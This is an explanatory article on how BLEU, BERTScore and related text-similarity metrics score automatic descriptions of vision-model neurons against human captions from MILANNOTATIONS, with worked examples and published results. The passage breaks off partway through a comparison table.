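# Text-similarity metrics for scoring neuron descriptions against human captions

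## Neuron descriptions and the human captions they are compared with

A text-similarity metric takes two pieces of text and returns a number for how close they are. Researchers built the best-known ones to grade machine translation and other generated text. In interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, they have a narrower use, which is scoring short descriptions of what single components of a vision model respond to, such as "splashes of water". Several methods write these descriptions automatically. A large model has thousands of components, too many for anyone to check every description by hand. But people have already written captions for about 20,000 components, so a researcher can score a new description by its closeness to the existing captions. This takes very little effort, but it is harder to tell whether the scores rank the description methods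 correctly. That depends first on what the two texts are about.

### Neurons and exemplar sets

A vision model passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Most of this literature studies convolutional networks, in which a layer consists of channels. Each channel slides one learned filter across its input and produces a grid of values, called the activation map, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Researchers call such a channel a neuron or a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any part of a network that gives a single number for an input.

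Methods reduce a channel's map to that single number, usually by taking its mean or maximum. A map with one small, intense spot has a high maximum but a low mean, so the two rules can select different images as the ones that activate a neuron most. Two methods can therefore describe different images for the same neuron.

Those images are the neuron's exemplar set. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define it as every input on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. Since they can't collect every possible input, they run a large image dataset through the network and keep the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly. They set the threshold at the 0.99 percentile of the neuron's activations, and a mask on each image highlights the regions that exceed it. A person or an automatic method then describes the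 highlighted regions.

A neuron's fifteen exemplar images leave out much of its behavior because they include only images on which it fired. For example, one neuron that Hernandez and colleagues discuss responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass with no animals around. Its exemplars can show that it responds to grass near animals, but not that it stays quiet when the animals are absent.

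The same description, such as "grass near animals", can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the highlighted regions have grass near animals in common. The strong claim is that the neuron fires when grass near animals is present and not otherwise. Oikarinen and colleagues have the strong claim in mind when they define a good explanation as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation.

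### Five methods and what they output

Five methods recur throughout the later sections. They work quite differently, but for text scoring, the form of their output matters most.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the oldest neuron-description method covered here. It uses Broden, an image dataset assembled for the paper, in which most labels mark individual pixels and concepts range from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. The method turns the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations into a mask and computes its intersection over union (IoU) with each concept's mask, which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The neuron is labeled with the concept that has the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

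*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula. The search starts from Broden concepts, joins them with AND, OR and NOT, and at each step keeps the ten formulas with the best IoU, up to a maximum length. The formulas are more accurate than single labels. For example, Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", while the longer formula shows that it detects sports fields in general, though not football fields. But the wording can be very odd. Another neuron gets "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", though Mu and Andreas recognize it as a detector of vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A person would write "vertical rails", which shares no words with the formula.

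MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, writes free text. It learns two models from human captions: one estimates how likely a person is to write a given description for these regions, the other how likely a person is to write it for any neuron at all. MILAN then picks the description that scores best on

log p(description | exemplars) − λ · log p(description), with λ = 0.2.

The second term is a penalty on phrases that would suit almost anything.

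*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) chooses a neuron's label from a list of 20,000 common English words. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, to measure how well each word fits each image in a large collection. The label is the word whose pattern of fit across the images best matches the neuron's pattern of activation. The images don't need labels, and the user can swap in another word list.

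*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method that combines existing models. An image captioner describes each of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses the captions into candidate phrases of one to five words. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate. The method chooses among the phrases by how strongly their pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original images.

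| Method | Source of the words | Form of output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels | One label | bullring |
| Compositional Explanations | Broden labels | Logical formula | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| MILAN | Model that learned from human captions | Free phrase | the top boundaries of horizontal objects |
| CLIP-Dissect | Word list that the user supplies | One label, usually a single word | nursery |
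| Describe-and-Dissect | General-purpose language model | Free phrase of about one to five words | colorful festive settings |

A text metric compares all of these descriptions with the same human captions, so some of the gap between two methods' scores will come from the form of their descriptions rather than from what the methods found out about the neuron.

### How people wrote the captions

The captions come from MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues collected to train MILAN. It covers seven networks: four image classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet152, each with one version for the ImageNet object dataset and one for the Places365 scene dataset), two versions of the image generator BigGAN, and DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet images without labels. The dataset has three captions for each of 20,272 neurons, or about 60,000 captions. The project's web page lists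 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions, but three per neuron would give only 51,000, so the paper's count of 20,272 neurons is the better one to cite.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the captions. For each neuron, they saw its 15 images with the active regions highlighted. They had to summarize everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, without mentioning that they were describing highlighted regions. According to the instructions, the regions might all show the same thing or "might show several different things". Given a mixed set of images, workers could follow these instructions either by listing the contents or by looking for a word that covered them all.

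To qualify, workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on at least 100 earlier tasks. They also had to pass a short test, in which they chose the best caption for two neurons from a network outside the dataset. They earned $0.08 per caption, or about $9.60 an hour, since each caption took about 30 seconds.

People spent about half a minute on each caption, and the average caption has 4.5 words. The whole dataset uses only 4,597 different words. Nouns make up 48.7% of all the words, prepositions 10.9% and adjectives 9.4%, but these proportions change with the depth of the layer. In the Places365 version of AlexNet, adjectives fall from 26.8% of the words for the first layer to 17.6% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 38.4% to 45.8%. As the layers get deeper, people's descriptions focus less on how things look and more on what they are.

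One neuron from the fourth convolutional layer of the ImageNet AlexNet has these three captions:

- "the legs of animals"
- "legs of birds and animals"
- "upper portion of animal legs"

The three writers saw the same thing, but one added birds and another mentioned only the upper part of the leg. For many other neurons, the three captions have much less in common. The captions are so short that a single added or missing word is a fifth or a quarter of the text.

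Unlike the other four methods, MILAN was trained on captions from this dataset. Hernandez and colleagues test it on neurons held out of training, but it has still learned the annotators' habits of phrasing. It imitates them imperfectly, as its descriptions average 2.7 words and use adjectives about twice as often as the human captions do.

### Class names as a second kind of reference

People don't have to caption the output neurons of an image classifier. The last layer has one neuron per class, and each is trained to fire on images of its class, so Oikarinen and Weng take the class name as the correct description. For the "sea lion" neuron, they measure how similar a method's description is to "sea lion".

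A class name identifies what an output neuron is for, and it doesn't depend on a worker's interpretation of 15 pictures. There is also only one per neuron, so no one has to reconcile three opinions. But class names exist only for the output layer, whose neurons are unusually easy to name. A method that does well on "sea lion" may do badly on a hidden neuron that responds to the lower edges of objects.

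Using class names as the reference answers also favors methods that choose descriptions from a list, because the list may contain the correct name. For this reason, Bai and colleagues left Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect out of their class-name comparison and compared Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN.

### Three questions about a description

The "quality" or "accuracy" of a neuron description can mean at least three things: whether the text matches what people wrote about the neuron, whether it fits the images that activate the neuron most, and whether it predicts the neuron's activations on images in general. Papers on neuron descriptions often treat these as a single measure.

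A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues' *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how three ways of judging a description can disagree. A neuron is shown images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires on only the first three. The right description is "pet". If a method proposes "animal" instead, a rater who sees only the three top images has no reason to object, because the description fits all of them. But "animal" predicts the neuron's activity poorly, because it applies to all six images and the neuron fires on half of them. The score against a human caption depends on what the worker wrote. If the worker wrote "animals", which is a reasonable summary of two dogs and a cat, the wrong description scores close to the maximum and "pet" scores lower.

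A metric can also give too low a score to two descriptions of the same visual concept. Bau and colleagues mention a neuron that Network Dissection labels "crosswalk" and a human annotator had called "horizontal lines". They treat the two as different descriptions of one concept, since a crosswalk is a set of painted lines. A rater who looked at the images might accept both, but a metric that uses only the two strings can detect the connection only from the words.

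Text similarity addresses only the first question. Oikarinen and colleagues don't consider it a very reliable way to evaluate explanations. They object that it assumes each neuron has a single correct text, when many neurons respond to several unrelated things or to graphical patterns that have no ready name. The objection seems right for those neurons but weaker for the animal-legs neuron above, which three people independently described in nearly the same phrase.

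The main argument for text similarity is its low cost. At eight cents per caption, the whole of MILANNOTATIONS cost just under $5,000 in wages, and anyone can reuse it to evaluate any number of new methods. Ratings of top images cost about the same per answer, but every new description needs new ratings. The third question is the most expensive to answer. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image in a dataset costs about $600 for one description of one neuron, although careful sampling greatly reduces this.

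### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

All the metrics first split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. BLEU, the oldest of the metrics, counts the tokens that two texts share. The others use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained encoder assigns to a token or a whole text. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

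Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. For vectors a and b it is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An encoder with only two dimensions might place "the legs of animals" at (3, 4), "upper portion of animal legs" at (4, 3) and "red stripes" at (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of the first two is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by the product of their lengths gives a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The dot product of the first and third is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. Vector length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so the result would still be 0 if the encoder had put "red stripes" at (8, −6). Cosine similarity ranges from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction.

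Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, and no single dimension has a meaning a person could name. Encoders also differ in the cosine they give to unrelated texts, which is often well above zero. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore be a strong match under one encoder and an unremarkable one under another.

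## BLEU: counting shared words and phrases

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translation, where it became the standard metric. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and uses no embeddings. "Animal legs", for example, contains two 1-grams and one 2-gram. A description scores well if most of its n-grams also occur in a human caption.

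### The formula

For each length n, BLEU computes a precision, pₙ, which is the fraction of the description's n-grams that appear in a caption. If there are several captions, an n-gram counts if it appears in any of them.

BLEU uses clipping to stop repetition from raising the score. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a single caption. For example, MILAN described one neuron as "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", while a person wrote "sign or monument, keyboard". "Sign" occurs twice in the description but only once in the caption, so p₁ is 1/12 instead of 2/12.

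Precision can't detect omissions, since a description that consists of one correct word has a p₁ of 1. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty. For a description of c words and a caption of r words,

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c < r.

With several captions, r is the length of the one closest in length to the description. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

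The part after BP is the geometric mean of the precisions. N is usually 4, which gives BLEU-4, while BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of words. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, the score is zero if any of them is zero.

### Scoring the animal-legs neuron

The AlexNet neuron from the previous section has the captions "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". Six possible descriptions score as follows against all three:

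| Description | Words matched | Pairs matched | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the legs of animals | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| legs of animals | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | undefined |
| animal legs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | undefined |
| legs | 1 of 1 | no pairs | 0.05 | undefined | undefined |
| legs of an animal | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
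| the wheels of animals | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

"Animal legs" is correct, and both its words and its one word pair match. But it has two words and the closest caption has four, so the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU-2 from 1 to exp(1 − 4/2), or about 0.37. "The wheels of animals" is wrong, but it matches "the", "of", "animals" and the pair "of animals", so its BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5, with no brevity penalty. The correct "legs of an animal" also scores 0.5, because BLEU gives "wheels" and "an" the same weight.

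The result for "animal legs" also depends on a single annotator. Without the third caption, no caption contains the singular "animal" or the pair "animal legs", so p₂ and the whole score fall to 0, while "the wheels of animals" stays at 0.5.

The brevity penalty is meant for translations, where a text much shorter than the reference has probably left something out. A two-word neuron description may have left out only "the" and "of". One-word labels, the usual output of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, are penalized most. Even when BLEU counts only single words, they can't score above 0.05 against captions of four or more words. BLEU is therefore not a fair way to compare these methods with one that writes phrases.

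### Why BLEU-4 fails on short texts, and what smoothing does

A description of fewer than four words has no 4-grams, so p₄ is 0 divided by 0. Some programs return zero and others skip the missing term. Descriptions of four words or more usually get zero as well, because they need to share a four-word phrase with a caption to score higher. Even people who agree about a neuron rarely use the same four-word phrase. No two of the three animal-legs captions share even a three-word phrase, so each would get a BLEU-4 of 0 against the other two.

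Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven versions. One replaces each zero match count with a small constant, which they set to 0.1. Another replaces the first zero with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and so on. A third adds one to both the match count and the total for every n above 1. These three give quite different BLEU-4 scores for the two descriptions:

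| Smoothing | animal legs | the wheels of animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 0 |
| Constant of 0.1 | undefined | 0.19 |
| Halving | undefined | 0.35 |
| Add one | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The first two methods change only the number of matches, so they can't fix a division by zero. Adding one turns 0/0 into 1/1, which gives "animal legs" perfect precision on three- and four-word phrases even though it contains none. Some software has an option to skip n-gram lengths longer than the text. With that option and halving, the correct description, "animal legs", scores 0.37 and "the wheels of animals" scores 0.35. Few papers mention this setting, although it can change which description scores higher.

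Defaults therefore matter. NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, computes BLEU-4 unless the user supplies other weights. Hugging Face's *sacrebleu / README.md*, which documents another common BLEU program, lists the halving method as the default.

Chen and Cherry found that smoothing slightly improved how often BLEU agreed with human judges about which of two translations was better. For translations into English, their correlations correspond to agreement on about 58% of pairs without smoothing and 62% with the best method. When they averaged scores over a whole translation system, the choice of smoothing method hardly affected the ranking of systems. They explain that all seven methods give fairly low scores to the sentences that need smoothing. Nearly all neuron descriptions need smoothing, so we can't assume that the choice of method matters as little for them.

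### Pooling the counts over many neurons

BLEU was originally designed to score a whole document at once, which avoids most zero scores. It adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing. With thousands of sentences, some four-word phrase will almost certainly match, so p₄ is above zero and smoothing is unnecessary. The same calculation over thousands of neurons gives a score that looks reasonable, but short descriptions still contribute nothing to p₃ or p₄.

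Suppose a method describes 100 neurons. For 99 of them, it writes a correct two-word description in which both words and the pair match. For the last, it reproduces a four-word caption exactly. All four precisions are then 1. If the closest caption always has four words, the brevity penalty makes the BLEU-4 score for the whole set 0.38. If the last description is instead "the wheels of animals", with the animal-legs captions as its references, no three-word phrase matches anywhere, and the score for all 100 neurons drops to 0 even though the other 99 descriptions are unchanged.

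A real dataset is large enough to prevent such a collapse, but p₃ and p₄ still come only from the longer descriptions. Pooling also doesn't remove the length penalty. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words and the human captions average 4.5, which would give a penalty of exp(1 − 4.5/2.7) = 0.51 and halve the score even if every word matched. The actual penalty would be milder, because BLEU uses whichever of the three caption lengths is closest to the description's.

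### How MILAN used BLEU

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses BLEU to determine when to stop training MILAN's captioning model. Hernandez and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data and stop when the model's BLEU score on that part hasn't improved for four passes through the data. For tests within a single network, where small training sets made training unstable, they wait for ten passes. To measure how well the finished descriptions agree with human captions, they use BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings rather than their spelling.

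This use of BLEU is less risky than using it to compare methods, because the candidates are versions of one model at different stages of training and write in much the same style and at similar lengths. But training may still stop when the model best imitates the annotators' phrasing, which may not be when it describes neurons best.

In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) modified MILAN's attention mechanism, which weighs the image features as the model chooses each word. They trained four models on the captions for networks that use Places365, and also tested the version of each model with the highest BLEU on validation data. These versions scored 2.9 to 5.5 points higher on test BLEU, on a scale of 100. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, changed by less than 0.006, rising for two models and falling for the other two.

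### Other word-overlap scores for neuron captions

Very few papers use BLEU or related metrics to score neuron descriptions against human captions. Besides the MAMI paper, the main example is *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023). Neither paper includes human ratings of the descriptions, so their results can show where the metrics disagree but not which one is right.

The disagreement is clearest in the results of Fauzulhaq and colleagues for two of the Places365 networks:

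| Attention mechanism | ResNet152: BLEU | ResNet152: BERTScore | BigGAN: BLEU | BigGAN: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau (as in MILAN) | 3.9 | 0.311 | 30.3 | 0.531 |
| Luong | 5.6 | 0.352 | 24.6 | 0.546 |
| Self-attention | 6.8 | 0.361 | 34.8 | 0.533 |
| Sum of all three (MAMI) | 8.5 | 0.350 | 32.2 | 0.533 |

On BigGAN, Luong attention has the lowest BLEU and the highest BERTScore. On ResNet152, the combined model has the highest BLEU but only the third-highest BERTScore. Several of the BERTScore gaps are tiny, and with one result per model, we can't distinguish them from noise. The BLEU differences are larger, but the paper doesn't give the maximum n-gram length or the smoothing method. Its printed formula also isn't standard BLEU, because a description with no matches would score 1 before the brevity penalty. The reported scores are so low that they probably come from ordinary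 BLEU software instead.

The gap between the two networks is much wider than any gap between models. Self-attention scores 6.8 on ResNet152 and 34.8 on BigGAN, at least partly because people described BigGAN's neurons in a more repetitive vocabulary. Annotators used 410 different words for 1,024 neurons in one BigGAN layer, and 986 for 512 neurons in one ResNet152 layer. A model that has learned a few stock phrases about stores and merchandise will often match BigGAN captions. BLEU scores are therefore comparable only on the same set of neurons.

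Dani and colleagues translate a vision model's features into a prompt for a language model, which then writes the description. They train this system, DeViL, on MILANNOTATIONS and compare it with ClipCap, an image captioner that works in a similar way. Besides BLEU-4, they report four metrics from image captioning. *Embodied Image Captioning* (2025) defines them as follows:

- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share, then combines its share of the description with its share of the caption.
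- METEOR matches single words, but also accepts word stems, synonyms and paraphrases. It penalizes matches that are scattered or out of order.
- CIDEr compares n-grams after giving less weight to those that are common across all captions.
- SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the two texts mention.

ROUGE-L doesn't solve the animal-legs problem. It allows gaps between the shared words, so "the wheels of animals" shares "the … of animals" with the first caption and scores 0.75, while "animal legs" scores only 0.57 against its best match. METEOR can match "animal" to "animals", which would help "animal legs" if the third caption were missing. CIDEr addresses a different weakness, the credit given for matching "the" and "of". Both are among the ten most frequent words in the captions for the Places365 AlexNet, so matching them would add little to the score, while matching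 "legs" or "wheels" would add more.

Averaged over 13 tests on held-out neurons, the two systems scored as follows:

| Metric | ClipCap | DeViL |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 3.99 | 6.28 |
| METEOR | 9.62 | 11.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr | 25.1 | 33.7 |
| SPICE | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| BERTScore | 0.381 | 0.382 |

DeViL leads by 57% on BLEU-4 and by 34% on CIDEr, but by almost nothing on BERTScore. Dani and colleagues argue that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking, and they take the other metrics as support for DeViL. All five metrics favor DeViL, which is some evidence that it is better, especially since METEOR and SPICE don't depend on long exact phrases. The 57% lead is weaker evidence, because both BLEU-4 scores are very low and a modest number of extra four-word matches could produce the gap. MILAN has only a BERTScore in this comparison, 0.362, so we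 can't tell whether DeViL beats it on word overlap.

*CIDEr* (2014) reports that BLEU-4 picks the caption people prefer in about 75% of pairs of ordinary image captions, but those captions are usually full sentences.

### When exact words are enough

Word overlap is most useful when the correct answer has a fixed wording, as it does for a classifier's output neurons if a method chooses its labels from a list that includes the class names. BLEU is unnecessary in this case because top-1 accuracy, the share of neurons whose label is exactly the class name, is simpler. Its only settings are how to treat capitals and plurals.

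BLEU's partial credit can mislead. For the "sea lion" neuron, single-word BLEU gives 0.5 to "sea snake", 0.37 to "lion" and 0 to "seal", although a seal is the closest of the three to a sea lion. Top-1 accuracy counts all three as wrong.

Exact matching is too strict for methods that write free text, since a good phrase may never use the class name. Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations* instead compares Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN on class names using BERTScore and two cosine similarities between embeddings. These metrics can give "seal" some credit for being close to "sea lion".

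## BERTScore: matching words by meaning in context

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces BLEU's exact word matches with degrees of similarity. It compares every word of the description with every word of the caption and scores each word by its similarity to its closest match, even if the two words differ. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning, because the first shares two words with the reference and the second shares only "cars". BERTScore can match "imported" to "foreign" and "consumers" to "people".

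### From word vectors to F1

The vectors come from an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text. Its embeddings are contextual, so a word's vector depends on the words around it. "Crane" gets one vector in "a crane lifting steel" and another in "a crane standing in water". The encoder computes new vectors at every layer. For English, Zhang and colleagues use the 17th of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translations, while the last layers do clearly worse.

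The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of words. Suppose a method writes "animal legs" and a person wrote "the legs of animals". These cosines are invented, and more spread out than real ones:

| Caption word | animal | legs |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| legs | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| of | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| animals | 0.90 | 0.50 |

BERTScore keeps only the highest value for each word, which Zhang and colleagues call greedy matching. Precision is the average over the description's words, so it uses the highest value in each column: (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. Recall is the average over the caption's words and uses the highest value in each row: (0.45 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90)/4 = 0.675. F1 combines the two. If xᵢ are the caption's word vectors and yⱼ the description's, all scaled to length one, then

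P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Here F1 is 0.78, whereas BLEU-2 against this caption alone would be 0.

Precision is high because both words of the description are right. Recall is lower because "the" and "of" have no good match. If the method had written only "legs", precision would rise to 0.95, recall would fall to 0.575, and F1 would drop to 0.72. Recall would fall because the closest match left for "animals" would be "legs". If the method had written the four-word phrase and the person the two-word one, precision and recall would swap and F1 would still be 0.78. F1 therefore falls whether the description is shorter or longer than the caption, but far less abruptly than BLEU does under its brevity penalty.

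Greedy matching also has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so several words in one text can match the same word in the other. In MILAN's description "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", both occurrences of "sign" get full credit for the single "sign" in the human caption. Other metrics limit how often a word can be matched, but Zhang and colleagues tried one such scheme in place of greedy matching and found no consistent improvement.

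BERTScore is fast to compute. Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, scoring one description per neuron against all 60,000 captions in MILANNOTATIONS would take about five minutes.

### Weighting rare words

When all words have equal weight, BERTScore can still give the wrong description of the animal-legs neuron a higher score. If identical words in slightly different contexts have a cosine of 0.95, and "wheels" and "legs" have a cosine of 0.60, then "the wheels of animals" has a precision, recall and F1 of (3 × 0.95 + 0.60)/4 = 0.86, compared with 0.78 for "animal legs". It scores higher because three of its four words, including "the" and "of", match almost perfectly.

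Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction, inverse document frequency (idf), which gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word is

idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w).

If half of all captions contain "the" and half contain "of", each gets a weight of 0.7. A word in one caption out of 20, say "animal" or "animals", gets 3.0, and one in a hundred, say "legs" or "wheels", gets 4.6. Precision and recall become weighted averages, and the order changes:

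| Description | F1, equal weights | F1, idf weights |
|---|---|---|
| animal legs | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| the wheels of animals | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Idf weighting is off by default. According to the PyPI page for the official *BERTScore* package, idf weights become unreliable when there are few reference texts. The full MILANNOTATIONS dataset has plenty, but a test on a hundred neurons may not.

Weighting can't help when the encoder gives two different words similar vectors. This tends to happen when the words occur in the same contexts, even if they can't both be true. Among 560 translations, Zhang and colleagues found one that had "Tuesday" where the reference had "Monday". BERTScore ranked it 135th, while human raters ranked it 413th.

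### Several captions for one neuron

When there are several reference captions, Zhang and colleagues score the description against each one and keep the highest score. The text-comparison library string2string takes the highest precision, recall and F1 separately, so the three numbers may come from different captions. For "animal legs", the best precision would probably come from "upper portion of animal legs", which contains both words exactly, and the best recall from the shorter "the legs of animals".

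### Precision, recall or F1?

BERTScore matches human judgments of translations more often than BLEU does. Zhang and colleagues tested it on translations from seven languages into English. Depending on the language, BERTScore's correlations with human judgments correspond to agreement on 63% to 78% of translation pairs, compared with 57% to 71% for BLEU. The researchers recommend F1 because it did well in all these tests, whereas precision was best in some and recall in others.

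Their results for image captions, which are closer to neuron descriptions, are quite different. People had judged twelve captioning systems by how often their captions were at least as good as a human's. The correlations with those judgments were:

| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.02 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.11 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.89 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.92 |

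Only twelve systems were compared, but the gap between recall and F1 is very large. In a test on shortened texts, recall also tracked people's ratings of meaning better than precision did (0.64 against 0.36), while precision tracked ratings of grammar better (0.47 against 0.29). *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses F1 to evaluate MILAN, but given these results, F1 isn't obviously the best choice for neurons. Recall alone would be easy to exploit, though, because a method could raise it by listing more things. Each extra word adds a column to the matrix, and apart from changes in context, a new column can raise a row's maximum but never lower it.

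### Rescaling

Real cosines between contextual embeddings lie in a narrow range near the top of the scale. Two unrelated English sentences get a BERTScore of about 0.83 from RoBERTa-large. To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues pair up random sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, and average the BERTScore of a million such pairs. This average is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is

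(x − b)/(1 − b).

In an example on the package page, rescaling changes a raw F1 of 0.9593 to 0.7590, which implies that b is 0.8312. Zhang and colleagues report a translation result of 0.9433 raw and 0.6642 rescaled, which gives the same b to three decimals. Since 1 − b is 0.1688, rescaling makes every difference between scores about six times as large.

Rescaling doesn't change which of two methods scores higher, as long as both scores come from the same encoder and settings. But it does change the percentage difference between them. MILAN's 0.38 on one network is 58% higher than Network Dissection's 0.24. On the raw scale, with the baseline above, the same two scores would be 0.895 and 0.872, a difference of less than 3%.

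Zhang and colleagues describe b as a lower bound, but they compute it as an average, so some unrelated pairs fall below zero after rescaling. The baseline also differs between encoders. Hugging Face's *BERT Score* documentation uses DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to score two pairs of unrelated phrases. "Hello world" and "goodnight moon" get 0.74, while "general kenobi" and "the sun is shining" get 0.57. Both values would be far below the baseline for RoBERTa-large.

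A BERTScore is hard to interpret without its settings. The original package and Hugging Face's version both leave rescaling off by default. The original package's PyPI page lists RoBERTa-large as the default for English but recommends a newer model whose scores agree better with human judgments. It also recommends publishing the identifying code printed with each result, which records the encoder, layer, idf setting, software version and rescaling.

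### Why MILAN scores 0.38 in one paper and 0.82 in another

Published scores for neuron descriptions fall into two separate ranges. Hernandez and colleagues report 0.01 to 0.52, while Bai and colleagues report 0.82 to 0.83 in their main test on output neurons and average scores of 0.84 to 0.85 on hidden neurons. Neither group names its encoder or says whether it rescaled its scores, so readers have to infer the settings from the scores themselves.

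Hernandez and colleagues almost certainly rescaled their scores, because even unrelated phrases score above 0.5 with the encoders discussed here, and a raw average of 0.01 is hardly possible. The scores of Bai and colleagues look like raw F1 from RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English. They lie in a narrow range close to its baseline. This inference is weaker, since another encoder with a different baseline could produce the same values.

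If the baseline of 0.8312 is right, it converts their scores for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 classifier, where the reference is the class name. The last three rows come from a smaller test on 26 of these neurons, in which they changed the language model that condenses the image captions.

| Descriptions | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.8206 | −0.06 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.8286 | −0.02 |
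| Describe-and-Dissect, captions chosen from a word list | 0.8262 | −0.03 |
| 26 neurons, GPT-3.5 Turbo (as in the full method) | 0.8172 | −0.08 |
| 26 neurons, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.8340 | 0.02 |
| 26 neurons, LLaMA2 | 0.8105 | −0.12 |

Both methods in the main comparison score slightly below random pairs of sentences. Describe-and-Dissect scores 0.008 higher than MILAN on the raw scale, or about 0.05 higher after rescaling. Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA2 both improve the method on every metric, but its BERTScore is lower with LLaMA2 than with the model LLaMA2 replaced.

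The conversion shows that 0.82 doesn't mean "82% similar", but a score below the baseline doesn't prove that the descriptions are unrelated to the class names. A random web sentence may have twenty or more tokens, including commas and articles, so most tokens have a fairly close match somewhere in the other sentence. A class name often has only one or two words, and every word of a five-word description must match one of those, so short texts probably have a lower baseline than 0.83. A fairer zero point would be the average score of the same descriptions against the wrong class names.

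Conversion doesn't make the two papers agree about MILAN either. Bai and colleagues report a score of 0.8472, or 0.09 after rescaling, for a version of MILAN trained on Places365 networks and tested on hidden neurons of the ImageNet ResNet152. Hernandez and colleagues got 0.33 when they trained MILAN on Places365 networks and tested it on ImageNet networks. Bai and colleagues used only 103 neurons, and the two groups may also have used different encoders or combined the three captions differently. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same scale, settings and neurons.

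### MILAN against other methods

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN with other methods on the four image classifiers, holding out one at a time. They trained MILAN on the captions for all the other networks in MILANNOTATIONS, had it describe the held-out classifier's neurons, and scored the descriptions against the human captions. "Captioning alone" is MILAN without its penalty on generic phrases.

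| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
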